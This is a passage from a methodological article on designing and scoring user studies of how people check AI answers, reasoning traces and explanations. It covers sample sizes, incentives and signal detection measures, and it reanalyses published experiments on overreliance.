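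Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that the two together could do better than either alone. On beer reviews, people got 82% right alone and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw an explanation got 88%. People working with the AI also did better than either alone on book reviews and law-school questions, and again explanations brought no detectable improvement. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's top choice made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for people to see.

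Later work suggests that complementary performance is unusual. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations on average. The combination did better than either alone where people alone outperformed the AI. In one set of experiments with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task, people's accuracy at identifying birds rose from 81% alone to 90% with the AI. Their accuracy on fake hotel reviews rose from 55% to 69%, still below the AI's own 73%. The researchers guess that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

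Their 2026 analysis, which covers generative AI and almost entirely new studies, found a similar result. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) is one exception. People who managed stock with a language model's advice scored 0.534, about 10% more than the better of the two benchmarks (0.484). The "human-only" benchmark already included recommendations from a conventional algorithm, which made the comparison fairly demanding.

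The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect, while in their 2026 meta-analysis Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI gave an explanation. This doesn't show that explanations help people check the AI's answers. When the AI is better at the task than the person, explanations that only persuaded people to accept its answers would produce the same gain. The studies with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways.

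### Answering before seeing the AI

A reviewer who accepts 84 for Tony's average may have been persuaded by the model's answer or may have divided by two themselves. To tell these apart, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer before they saw the AI's advice. Researchers can then count how often people with a wrong first answer switched to correct advice, and how often people with a correct one resisted wrong advice. With numerical answers, they can also measure how far people move toward the advice, which Ibrahim and colleagues list as "weight of advice". Somebody who first says 50, sees 84 and settles on 67 has moved half the way.

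One drawback of having reviewers answer before they see the model's answer is that it changes the behavior under study. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made their best decisions when they had to commit to a preliminary one. An explanation may then seem to add little because people have already done the thinking. Answering first also makes little sense where checking should be less work than solving, since no one would write a long proof before reviewing the model's. In those cases it's better to show the model's answer immediately and use a separate group, working without the model, to estimate what people would have said.

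### Payment and time

Participants in a study don't suffer the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, so researchers have to use pay to motivate careful checking. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers. Of the 88 that described their pay, 41 mentioned only a base payment, which rewards careful checking no more than clicking "accept" every time. Researchers mostly gave no reason for the amounts.

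A bonus for each correct answer is better, but people can earn most of it by copying a good AI. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents per correct review, so copying the AI on all 50 reviews earned $2.10 of a possible $2.50. Copying could not earn the extra 50 cents they paid for accuracy above 90%, or the dollar for accuracy above 95%. Their scheme for the law-school questions was weaker because copying the AI, which scored 65%, was enough to earn the $2 bonus for reaching 50%.

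*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) goes further and pays extra for independent effort when the AI's confidence is low. That may improve decisions, but to predict what doctors will do with a display, the bonus should reward whatever the hospital rewards. Hullman and colleagues add that researchers should score decisions by the same rule they used to pay for them. If the analysis counts a missed cancer ten times as much as a needless second look, the bonus should use the same weighting.

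The pilot should also test the time limit. Without a limit, a thorough participant can solve every problem from scratch, so a good explanation will save time rather than improve judgments. With a limit close to what reviewers have at work, the benefit shows up as accuracy instead. If the limit is too short, people guess, and long explanations do worse because nobody finishes reading them. Some researchers set a minimum time instead. Spitzer and colleagues made participants wait a few seconds before they could continue to the next page. In either case, the study should record the time spent on each item.

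### Between or within participants

In a between-participants design, each person sees one kind of explanation. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that slightly over 55% of them used this design, usually with at least 30 participants. In a within-participants design, each person sees every kind, which removes differences in ability from the comparison, needs fewer people and lets researchers ask participants which kind they prefer.

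The problem with the within-participants design is carry-over. Once a diagram has taught somebody to count Tony's trips, they'll probably count them in the next written solution too. Varying the order spreads this effect evenly over the formats but doesn't remove it, and the remaining carry-over may hide a real difference. Buçinca and colleagues mixed the designs by putting people without AI or without explanations in separate groups and showing everybody else both explanation formats in varying order. If a display teaches a way of checking, it is safer to use a separate group for every condition.

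### How many people

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies reported no power analysis. Researchers use this analysis to calculate how many participants they need for a target chance, usually 80%, of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

Suppose reviewers accept 54% of wrong answers without an explanation, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 44%. For two separate groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of judgments of wrong answers in each group is about

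7.85 × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.44 × 0.56) / 0.10² ≈ 388.

The term in brackets measures the random variation in the two groups, and 0.10 is the difference to detect. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a fall of 5 points instead of 10 would take roughly four times as many judgments, because the difference is squared.

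Judgments by the same person resemble each other, since some people accept nearly everything, so four judgments from one person carry less information than four from different people. If each person judges four wrong answers, 97 people per group would be enough only if all the judgments were independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between a person's judgments, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3, to about 504 per group, or 126 people. With a correlation of 0.3, each group would need about 184 people.

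Giving each person more items reduces the number of people needed, but with diminishing returns. With ten wrong answers per person, the study would need about 74 people per group. Even with unlimited items it would need about 39 per group, and participants would be exhausted long before the number fell that far. The number of items each person must check also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. Including four wrong answers takes 8 items if half are wrong and 40 if one in ten is.

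With 40 people per group and four wrong answers each, researchers could reliably detect only a fall of about 18 points or more. They should also allow for exclusions: Spitzer and colleagues recruited 186 people to end up with 160, and at that rate a group of 126 requires about 147 recruits. If everybody judges the same four wrong answers, the result may depend on a quirk of one of them, so it's better to draw each person's items from a larger pool.

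### Design faults and how they show in the data

Researchers can look for most of these signs in a pilot, while there is still time to change the design.

| Design fault | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| The task is too hard for the reviewers | People working alone score near chance, and people with the AI accept right and wrong answers about equally often |
| The task is too easy | The answer-only group already rejects almost every wrong answer |
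| The AI is much better than the reviewers | Accuracy rises with the explanation but stays below the AI's own, and people accept more wrong answers |
| Reviewers have a false idea of the base rate | Acceptance drifts during the session, especially after the first few errors |
| Seeded errors stand out | People catch them far more often than natural errors of the same kind, or without looking back at the question |
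| Right answers always have right explanations, and wrong answers wrong ones | Two of the four combinations are empty, so no analysis can separate the two effects |
| There is no answer-only group | The explanation group beats people working alone, but nothing shows how much the bare answer contributed |
| Pay rewards copying or speed | Many people agree with the AI on every item, or answer faster than anyone could read |
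| The time limit is too short | Many answers arrive in the last seconds, and accuracy falls as explanations get longer |
| One format affects the next | Results for a format depend on whether people saw it first or second |
| There are too few wrong answers or too few people | The margin of error includes both a large benefit and real harm, or the result disappears when one item is left out |
| More people drop out of one group | The groups differ in size, and those who remain in the smaller one did better on the screening questions |

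## Scoring the reviewers' judgments

For each judgment, researchers record whether the answer was right and whether the reviewer accepted it. They often also record which step the reviewer thought was wrong, how confident the reviewer was and how long the judgment took. Researchers can compute several scores from these data, and the choice of score can change which explanation looks best.

### Rates of acceptance and error

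Two rates fully describe a set of accept-or-reject judgments. H is the share of right answers that reviewers accept, and F is the share of wrong answers that they accept. F is therefore the rate of overreliance, and 1 − H is the rate of false alarms, in which a reviewer reports an error in correct work. (Psychology textbooks usually call F the false-alarm rate, because they count mistaken yeses.)

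Two other common scores also depend on p, the share of answers that are right:

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

false trust = (1 − p) × F / [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is what a manager needs to know about work that has passed review. Both scores change with the AI's error rate, even if reviewers behave as before, because both formulas contain p.

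### The false-trust study

Palod and colleagues measured these rates for the kinds of text in their calculus example. They recruited high-school graduates online, 25 for each of five conditions, and showed each person eight of DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted problems that participants couldn't solve but whose explanations they could follow. Four problems were the same for everybody, and the other four varied at random. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

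| What reviewers saw | H | F | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(H and F imply accuracies of 53.1% for the answer alone and 57.5% for summaries, slightly different from the reported ones.)

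Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust over the answer alone. But in their table, false trust was highest for the answer alone, and all four kinds of text reduced it. With full traces, people accepted wrong answers as often as with the answer alone, and accepted right ones almost 15 points more often. Summaries improved both rates a little. Only one-sided explanations made people accept more wrong answers, by about 4 points, but they also made people accept more right answers, by about 14.

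### Discrimination and acceptance bias

Still, people who saw full traces accepted more answers, and F and H alone don't show how much of that was persuasion. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accept answers. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of radiologists in the 1940s, who sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some needed less evidence than others before they reported a problem. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

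The theory assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of how sound each answer is. Right answers seem sounder on average, but the impressions overlap because some wrong answers look good and some right ones look suspicious. The reviewer accepts any answer whose apparent soundness exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F, and the only way to raise H while lowering F is to reduce the overlap.

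Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. Acceptance bias, written c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between those averages. Both can be calculated from H and F using the function z, which converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

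d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of 0 means that reviewers can't tell right from wrong at all. A negative c means that they lean towards accepting. For the full traces, z(0.750) is 0.67 and z(0.540) is 0.10, so d′ is 0.57 and c is −0.39. The same calculation for every condition gives:

| What reviewers saw | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 0.57 | −0.39 |
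| Summary of the trace | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw full traces discriminated about as well as people who saw two-sided explanations, but they were also more willing to accept answers. If they had been only as willing as the two-sided group, they would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, almost exactly what the two-sided group did. So these figures don't support the finding that only two-sided explanations improve discrimination. Two-sided explanations stand out here because they improved discrimination without making people more willing to accept answers.

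None of these values is high. According to the theory, a reviewer who saw a right and a wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 66% of the time with a d′ of 0.57, 54% with a d′ of 0.16, and 50% by guessing.

The formulas assume that reviewers' impressions follow a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Researchers can't confirm this from accept-or-reject judgments alone, and if it's false, d′ may change when only the reviewers' leaning toward accepting or rejecting has changed. Researchers can check whether the spreads are equal if they also collect confidence ratings.

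### What 25 people per condition can show

The differences between conditions are also small for a study of this size. Each group made about 200 judgments. The accuracy gap between two-sided explanations and the answer alone is 6.6 points, and if all judgments were independent, its standard error would be

√(0.604 × 0.396 / 200 + 0.538 × 0.462 / 200) ≈ 0.049.

The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, or 9.7 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 16. The gap for full traces is the same size and just as uncertain. Each d′ has a margin of about ±0.36, which is too wide to rank the four kinds of text. Even the extra leaning with full traces, compared with two-sided explanations, is within the margin of error. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests.

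Pooling judgments can also understate discrimination when reviewers differ in how readily they accept answers. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 1, but one leans strongly towards accepting and the other equally strongly towards rejecting. The first accepts 93% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones, and the second accepts 31% and 7%. Together they accept 62% and 38%, which gives a d′ of only 0.62. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise pooling judgments only from people with similar discrimination and bias. If reviewers who saw two-sided explanations varied more in bias than those who saw traces, pooling would understate their discrimination by more.

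Calculating d′ for each person avoids this but requires more than four right and four wrong answers per person. Many people will accept all four right answers, and z(100%) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so 4 out of 4 becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. But with so few items, the correction largely determines the result. It's better to give each person more items, or to fit a statistical model that estimates the group's average d′ and c while allowing individuals to differ.

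### Familiarity and helpfulness

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Palod and colleagues report accuracy separately for the three levels.

| What reviewers saw | Knew it | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
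| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

When people knew the solution, they did best with the answer alone. That makes sense, since they could compare it with their own, but this column contains few judgments. For example, the 61.5% for two-sided explanations is probably 8 out of 13. The people who knew the solution also had to give their own answer first, and the others did not, so the columns differ in procedure as well as knowledge.

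When people thought they might solve the problem, two-sided explanations did best, almost 17 points above the answer alone. When they couldn't solve it, full traces had both the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust (43.9%, against 45.9% for two-sided explanations). The differences between kinds of text are again too small to trust, but in both groups every kind of text did better than the answer alone. People probably need an explanation most when they can't produce their own answer to compare.

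After each judgment, participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of full traces. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they called a full trace helpful and 35.6% when they called it unhelpful, but they were right less often when they called it helpful (55.8% against 66.7%). With two-sided explanations, they were right more often when they found the text helpful (64.0% against 50.9%).

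Palod and colleagues suggest people are convinced that the model reasoned well when its trace seems helpful. But people rated the traces' helpfulness after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. R1's traces may also have been more confused when it was heading for a wrong answer, in which case an unhelpful trace was a useful warning. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have separate readers rate the traces without judging the answers.

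### When the AI is usually right

Half of the answers in the study were wrong, far more than most people would tolerate from a product. Suppose instead that the AI is right 95% of the time and that H and F stay the same. Out of 1,000 answers, 950 are right and 50 are wrong.

| Policy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50 | 0 |
| Review with full traces | 27 | 238 |
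| Review with two-sided explanations | 23 | 307 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 950 |

False trust falls from 41.9% to about 3.7% for full traces and from 40.9% to about 3.5% for two-sided explanations, even though the reviewers are no better than before. Their accuracy is about 74% with full traces and 67% with two-sided explanations, below the 95% they would get by accepting every answer. Review can still be useful, because accepting a wrong answer may do far more harm than rejecting a right one.

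The best policy therefore depends on how bad an accepted error is relative to a needless rejection. Two-sided explanations catch about 3.6 more errors than full traces but cause about 69 more needless rejections, so they are better than full traces only if an accepted error is at least 20 times as bad as a needless rejection. Accepting everything is best if this ratio is below about 10, full traces are best between about 10 and 20, and not using the AI at all is best above about 27. If half the answers were wrong, the break-even ratio between two-sided explanations and full traces would be close to 1 instead of 20. All of these thresholds are rough because H and F are uncertain.

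Real reviewers probably wouldn't keep the same H and F, since people who know that an AI is usually right should accept more. Signal detection theory gives the best leaning for any situation. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains, it depends on discrimination, on the base rate and on what each outcome costs or gains. If k is the cost of accepting a wrong answer divided by the cost of rejecting a right one, then

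best c = ln[k × (1 − p) / p] / d′.

In the original experiment, p was one half and both mistakes cost 25 cents, so the logarithm was zero and the best policy was not to lean either way. All five groups leaned towards accepting, and the full-trace and one-sided groups leaned about twice as far as the others.

With p at 95%, k at 10 and a d′ of 0.55, the best c is about −1.17. Reviewers with that c accept 41 of the 50 wrong answers and reject 71 of the 950 right ones. They miss most errors, but they can't do better with so little discrimination. If a display raised d′ to 2, reviewers with the best c for that d′ would accept 12 wrong answers and reject 89 right ones. Training or a warning can change how willing reviewers are to accept answers, but the gains are small without better discrimination.

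### Localization, confidence and time

A reviewer can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, so many studies also score localization, the ability to point to the faulty step. The safest score is the share of all wrong answers for which the reviewer names the faulty step. If reviewers reject 60 of 100 wrong answers and name the faulty step in 45 of those 60, their score is 45%. Some researchers might instead report 75%, the share among rejected answers, but reviewers can raise that figure by rejecting only answers with the most obvious errors.

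Researchers need to decide in advance which step reviewers should identify as the error. If a solution to the problem about Tony's trips uses the wrong running speed, every later total will be wrong too, so researchers usually count only the first faulty step as the right answer. Guessing also raises scores more when solutions are short, since a random choice among six steps is right 17% of the time.

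Confidence calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If a reviewer is well calibrated, about 80% of the judgments they make with 80% confidence are correct. A scale from 1 to 7 can't show this, because a 5 doesn't stand for any particular probability. If reviewers give their confidence as percentages, researchers can measure overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from average confidence. They can also use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If an answer is wrong, a reviewer who gave it a 90% chance of being right scores 0.81, while one who gave it 60% scores 0.36.

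Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. In a study where half the answers are wrong, a reviewer who gives every answer a 50% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but hasn't separated right answers from wrong ones. Even a 1-to-7 scale can measure discrimination. Researchers can order the judgments from "surely wrong" to "surely right" and calculate how often a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. This score, the area under the ROC curve, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It takes into account every possible threshold for accepting an answer, not just the one each reviewer happened to adopt.

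The median review time is safer to report than the mean, because a few people always leave the page open while they do something else. Time also needs to be reported with d′, because a display that makes people faster may only make them accept answers sooner. Palod and colleagues expected their study to take about 20 minutes, or at most two and a half minutes per problem. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 answers would take up to 42 hours. If the AI were right 95% of the time and reviewers had full traces, they would catch 23 errors, spending up to 1.8 hours on review for each one. They would also reject 238 correct answers, and dealing with those would take more time.

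### Relying on right and wrong advice

H and F don't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. In studies where people answer first, researchers can look only at the cases where the person and the AI disagree. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two measures for this:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

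relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

A reviewer raises the first measure by changing an initial answer of 84 to the AI's 56, and the second by keeping an initial answer of 56 when the AI gives 84. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both.

Schemmer and colleagues tested 199 people on hotel reviews, and half of the people saw explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict. Each person judged 16 reviews as genuine or fake, and the AI was wrong about half of the reviews. Explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant change, while relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that explanations reduced underreliance without simply making people follow the AI more.

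They also take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But without explanations, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they mostly kept their first answers either way. With explanations, the figures were 38.9% and 30.5%, which suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong. The gap between the two rates was about 7 points larger with explanations, but the standard error was about 6 points, so the evidence that explanations caused the increase is weak.

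People can lose a lot of accuracy by being reluctant to switch to an AI's answer when the AI is better than they are. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Their final answers were right in about 52% of these disagreements, whereas always siding with the AI would have been right in about 62%.

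Berger and colleagues compared giving people the AI's advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, sensitivity is nearly the same for people with advice (d′ about 0.43) and the second person (d′ about 0.48), but people with advice lean against the AI (c about 0.63) while the second person leans toward it (c about −0.31). The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

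Counting only overreliance would make this result look odd, because people accepted more wrong answers from the AI under the better procedure. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to calling every accepted error overreliance, because a sensible person may follow an AI that is probably right but turns out to be wrong. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They measure both in money or points, so how often people follow an AI that is no better than they are has little effect on the measured loss.

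Researchers still define appropriate reliance in different ways (Raees and Papangelis found three views of it in their 22 studies), so a reported improvement in it needs a closer look. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. The researchers then tested whether explanations increased agreement with right advice more than with wrong advice. They found no detectable difference and warn against taking the improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

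## Testing written explanations and reasoning traces

In several experiments, people who read a language model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones. One experiment found no such harm, and in another, people got better at both accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones. Some researchers compared explanations with the answer alone and others with the source documents, so findings on whether explanations help can differ without contradicting each other.

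### Explanations in place of evidence

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, as a fact-checker. Eighty crowd workers, in five groups of 16, judged 20 claims each about subjects covered in Wikipedia. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other, and half were true. For each claim, a search program picked ten Wikipedia passages, and ChatGPT used them to write a short paragraph explaining whether the claim was true. ChatGPT's verdict was right 78% of the time.

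| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

(The last two columns follow from the accuracies if agreeing with ChatGPT's verdict counts as accepting it, even in the groups that never saw the verdict.)

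Overall, people did about equally well with explanations (74%) and passages (73%), and explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation scored 14 points lower than people who saw only the claim. This difference is uncertain, because each person saw only four or five wrong explanations and the standard error is about 8 points. The 19-point gap between explanations and passages on these claims is somewhat more certain.

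The d′ values suggest that people were better at telling ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones with explanations than with no help. The values are too uncertain (about ±0.35 each) to rank the four kinds of help. Acceptance bias differed more, with people leaning much further towards ChatGPT's verdict when they had read its explanation. Si and colleagues had no group that saw the verdict without the explanation, so the verdict alone may have caused much of that leaning.

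A study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found a similar pattern with a newer model. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 crowd workers to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. Each person judged 15 answers, and on average 30% were wrong. The researchers had created the errors by asking the model for plausible but incorrect answers. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw only an explanation by the model GPT-OSS-20B.

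The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, but the instructions described the explanations as a different AI's assessment of whether the answer was correct. The explanations were therefore more biased than the participants knew. For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why they were wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations.

Accuracy was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and the differences were not significant. But people accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the answers respectively. With 30% of the answers wrong, these figures imply the following rates:

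| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 | 33.0 |
| Explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 | 25.4 |

The overall accuracies don't show this large difference in overreliance because most answers were right, and the explanation group accepted nearly all of those. Discrimination was again similar across the groups, though the value for explanations is rough because 98% is so close to 100%. Irons and colleagues suggest that people stay engaged when a tool finds the relevant text but become complacent when it also recommends a decision.

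For single facts, such as a location, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people did significantly better with the full article than with the explanation. They also seemed to do slightly worse with the three paragraphs than with the article, and they rejected more answers. This may be because summaries draw on parts of the article that the paragraphs leave out. Irons and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory.

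### Evidence within reach

The people who relied on explanations in the CSIRO study couldn't consult the article. Si and colleagues tried a natural remedy with their last group, showing evidence passages beside the explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong, adding the passages raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, but the 95% margin is about 14 points, so the true effect could range from a small loss to a large gain. People did read the passages. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, and when they overruled a wrong explanation, they cited the passages as their reason 63.5% of the time.

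The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* is more encouraging. 208 crowd workers saw eight claims, each with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B and the model's certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of what made the model more or less certain. Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

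| What people saw besides the verdict and evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

None of the differences between the groups was significant, and d′ was about 1 in all three. The explanations had no detectable effect on overreliance, and they didn't help people tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. Because each group judged only about 276 wrong verdicts, explanations of the verdict could still have increased overreliance by up to about 12 points.

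The researchers think the evidence documents protected people from being misled. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. The explanations seem to have replaced some reading, since 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

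Other features of the design may have encouraged caution. People used 63% of the verdicts when the displayed certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was below. They could also choose "do more research" without doing the research, which they would have to do at work. The researchers added that choice after a pilot that asked whether each claim was true or false. In the pilot, people read the documents and mostly ignored the AI.

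Outside such experiments, readers usually have to click a link to see the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources, even though they clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. Kim and colleagues had checked that the linked pages were accurate, so the benefit may have come more from the sources' credibility than from what people read in them. People might trust a chatbot just as much if it cited a respectable page that didn't support its answer.

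Kim and colleagues also studied inconsistencies in the AI's output, which can warn readers that something is wrong. Si and colleagues saw this warning effect in their participants' comments. When people with only an explanation overruled a wrong verdict, they most often pointed to a contradiction (40.7%). For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so readers may have fewer such clues.

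### Highlighting the facts

In many reasoning problems, the question contains all the evidence needed. Highlighting can show the reviewer where the model used each piece of evidence. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a model repeats the question with the key facts in colour, then uses the same colours for those facts in its step-by-step answer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the display on 63 students, who each judged ten answers to school maths problems and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw highlighted answers, and the others saw the same text without the colours.

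| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78.8% | 27.8% | 62.4 |
| Highlighted text | 84.5% | 45.2% | 47.3 |

The students who saw highlights were about a quarter faster. They also accepted far more wrong answers, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors if the two groups were equal in size. The increase in right answers accepted was less than one standard error and could easily be chance. Unlike the explanations in earlier experiments, the highlights may have reduced students' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, with d′ falling from 1.39 to 1.14.

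The problem about Tony's trips suggests why. In the faulty solution that ends in 84, highlights would link the distance, the two speeds and the three days to the lines that use them, and every link would be correct. The mistake is the 2 in the final division, which doesn't come from the question and so would have no colour. A reviewer who sees that every coloured fact matches may feel the checking is done.

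Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right far more than half the time, and they estimate that highlights would improve reviewers' overall accuracy in practice. On these figures, that is true if the model is right more than about 75% of the time and accepting a wrong answer is no worse than rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the model would have to be right about 97% of the time. Models that highlight facts in this way also answer slightly more questions correctly, but the experiment did not measure this benefit because it used the same answers with and without highlights.

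### Opposite results on law-school questions

Two 2026 experiments compared explanations with bare answers on logic questions like those used in American law school admissions, and their results conflict sharply.

The larger study, reported in *Explaining Too Much* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), had 559 participants in the United States. Each answered ten questions with a chatbot available. The chatbot showed one group only its answer, a second group a full reasoning trace before the answer, and a third group a summary of the trace with the answer. The chatbot answered five of the ten questions correctly.

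| What people saw | Average score out of 10 | Their own estimate | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Full trace | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |
| Summary of the trace | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |

Summaries made people trust the AI more and enjoy using it more, but they didn't improve scores. People who saw summaries scored an average of 0.07 questions lower than those who saw only answers, with a margin of error of about 0.3. With a sample this large, any benefit was probably smaller than a quarter of a question. Both groups used GPT-5.

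Full traces lowered the average score by 0.72 questions, but it's hard to say why. GPT-5's full trace isn't available, so the researchers used a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, for that group. They also hid its answer behind a button until the trace had finished. They chose questions on which the two models scored equally, but one model may still have written more clearly than the other. About a tenth of the full-trace group described the text as a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it. Another 35% said they had mostly taken their answers from the model, compared with 27.5% of those who saw summaries.

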